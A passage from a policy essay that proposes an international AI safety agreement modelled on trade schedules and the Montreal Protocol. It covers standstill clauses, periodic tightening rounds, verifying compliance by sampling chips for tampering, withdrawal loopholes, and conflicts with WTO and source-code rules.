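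A ratchet towards stricter rules would be harder to build. The chip would need a precise test of whether a new rule was stricter than the old one, because it couldn't weigh arguments as a committee can. The answer is often unclear, as it was when Anthropic reworded its weapons threshold.

### A schedule for each country

Governments can begin without special chips. Each could attach a national schedule to a short agreement, listing its existing AI safety laws and promising not to weaken them.

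| Subject | An existing rule | A tighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | California requires one from large developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations | A lower figure |
| Urgent incidents | California requires a report within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | A shorter deadline or more kinds of incident |
| Damage to critical infrastructure | The EU's Code of Practice sets two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption | A shorter deadline |
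| Checks before release | China requires a security assessment for public AI services that could influence public opinion | A further assessment for severe risks |

The last entry shows why a government should not bind all its AI laws. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the Chinese assessment also checks whether a model upholds "core socialist values". A standstill on the whole law would turn political censorship into an international obligation. The entry should cover only tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons.

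The American schedule would have the opposite problem, since there is no comprehensive federal AI law to list. It could include the laws of California and New York, as trade schedules include regional measures. The federal government would then be promising not to override those laws unless it replaced them with something at least as strict, a promise the White House does not currently want to make.

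A standstill clause only stops countries from weakening rules they already have, so the agreement would also need periodic negotiating rounds to add or tighten rules. Suppose three invented countries sign. Norland requires developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, Estmark within 72, and Sudmark has no rule. The standstill prevents Norland and Estmark from lengthening their deadlines but requires nothing of Sudmark. Two years later, the three countries agree on a maximum of 48 hours. Estmark must then shorten its deadline, and Sudmark must pass its first reporting law. Norland must keep its 24-hour deadline, because otherwise the new maximum would let it loosen its rule to 48.

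When states sign the agreement, they should promise to give countries like Norland credit for moving first, perhaps as extra time to meet a new requirement on another entry.

I would let members change figures and deadlines as the Montreal Protocol does, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a large majority. The old figure would stand until they agreed on a new one. Adding a new subject would require ratification. Members should make new pledges at least every two years, because the five years between Paris pledges would cover several generations of models. Loosening a rule would require the consent of nearly all members and a published case that the rule was mistaken. A standstill is the better clause here too, because a ratchet would discourage governments from trying strict new laws.

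National courts might not apply changes that the parties to a treaty agree on later. In 2006 a US appeals court held that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, on exempt uses of a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce. Each country should therefore pass a law that adopts future adjustments automatically or says who must put them into effect.

### Checking compliance and leaving

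Exporters notice a higher tariff when they pay it, and scientists can detect a banned gas in the air. Training an AI model produces no such public signal. Inspectors can check whether a law remains in force and whether developers file their reports, but they have a much harder time checking what happens inside a data centre.

Aarne and Petrie propose guarding against tampered chips by thoroughly testing a random sample of one in a thousand. If a cheat slips *n* tampered chips into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

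| Tampered chips | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | About 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | More than 99% |

Sampling would probably expose anyone equipping a large secret training centre. It would be nearly useless against anyone trying to smuggle out a finished model, because a single compromised chip may be enough for that. Aarne and Petrie therefore add other checks, including registers of chips and data centres, inspectors in the factories and searches by intelligence agencies. Older chips without the security processor would need separate controls.

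A country can also leave a treaty. The Paris Agreement lets a party withdraw on a year's notice once it has been a member for three years, and the United States has done so twice, most recently in January 2026. Under similar terms in an AI treaty, a country could prepare a forbidden training run, give notice and start the run on the day its obligations ended. A longer notice period would help a little. Keeping the old rules in force for any model or data centre the country had declared as a member would help more, though they would be hard to enforce after it left.

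The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which discouraged countries from staying outside. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out or left. That would help enforce the agreement, but it could also breach members' trade commitments.

### Conflicts with existing trade promises

AI safety rules can conflict with trade law even when no government intends protectionism. Suppose Norland allows only five companies to offer highly capable models, because its inspectors can't supervise more. If Norland has promised unlimited market access for the services concerned, the cap breaks that promise even though it treats domestic and foreign companies alike. It is less clear whether a ban on remote access to untested models would also break the promise. Norland would call the ban a safety standard,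 and an exporting country would call it a quota of zero, as Antigua did with the American ban on remote gambling.

Norland could rely on the exceptions for public order and protecting human life if its rule was necessary and it applied the rule evenly. The security exception may help less than governments assume. Apart from special cases such as nuclear materials and arms, it covers action taken in war or another "emergency in international relations". Mavroidis finds that panels have limited such emergencies to war-like situations or extremes such as a break in diplomatic relations. A precaution against a model that nobody has built yet doesn't easily fit that description.

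Trade rules on source code could also complicate inspection. The Trans-Pacific agreement forbids its members to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends the protection to algorithms, though it lets regulators demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. Neither rule was written with model weights in mind, but a developer that objected to a general duty to submit to audits could argue that they apply.

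NAFTA listed several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, whose trade rules would prevail if they conflicted with its own. An AI agreement could likewise include a clause giving its rules priority over trade rules between its members. The clause would not bind countries outside the agreement, which could still bring a WTO complaint if members refused to sell them chips.

Governments can prevent some of these disputes by reserving the right to adopt AI safety measures in any trade agreement they are still negotiating. The reservation should be limited to severe risks and require equal treatment of foreign and domestic developers, or governments would soon use it to keep out foreign competitors. For agreements already in force, each government would have to check its schedule before promising new AI restrictions, because under a negative list it may have opened AI services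 to foreign companies years before anyone thought of regulating them.
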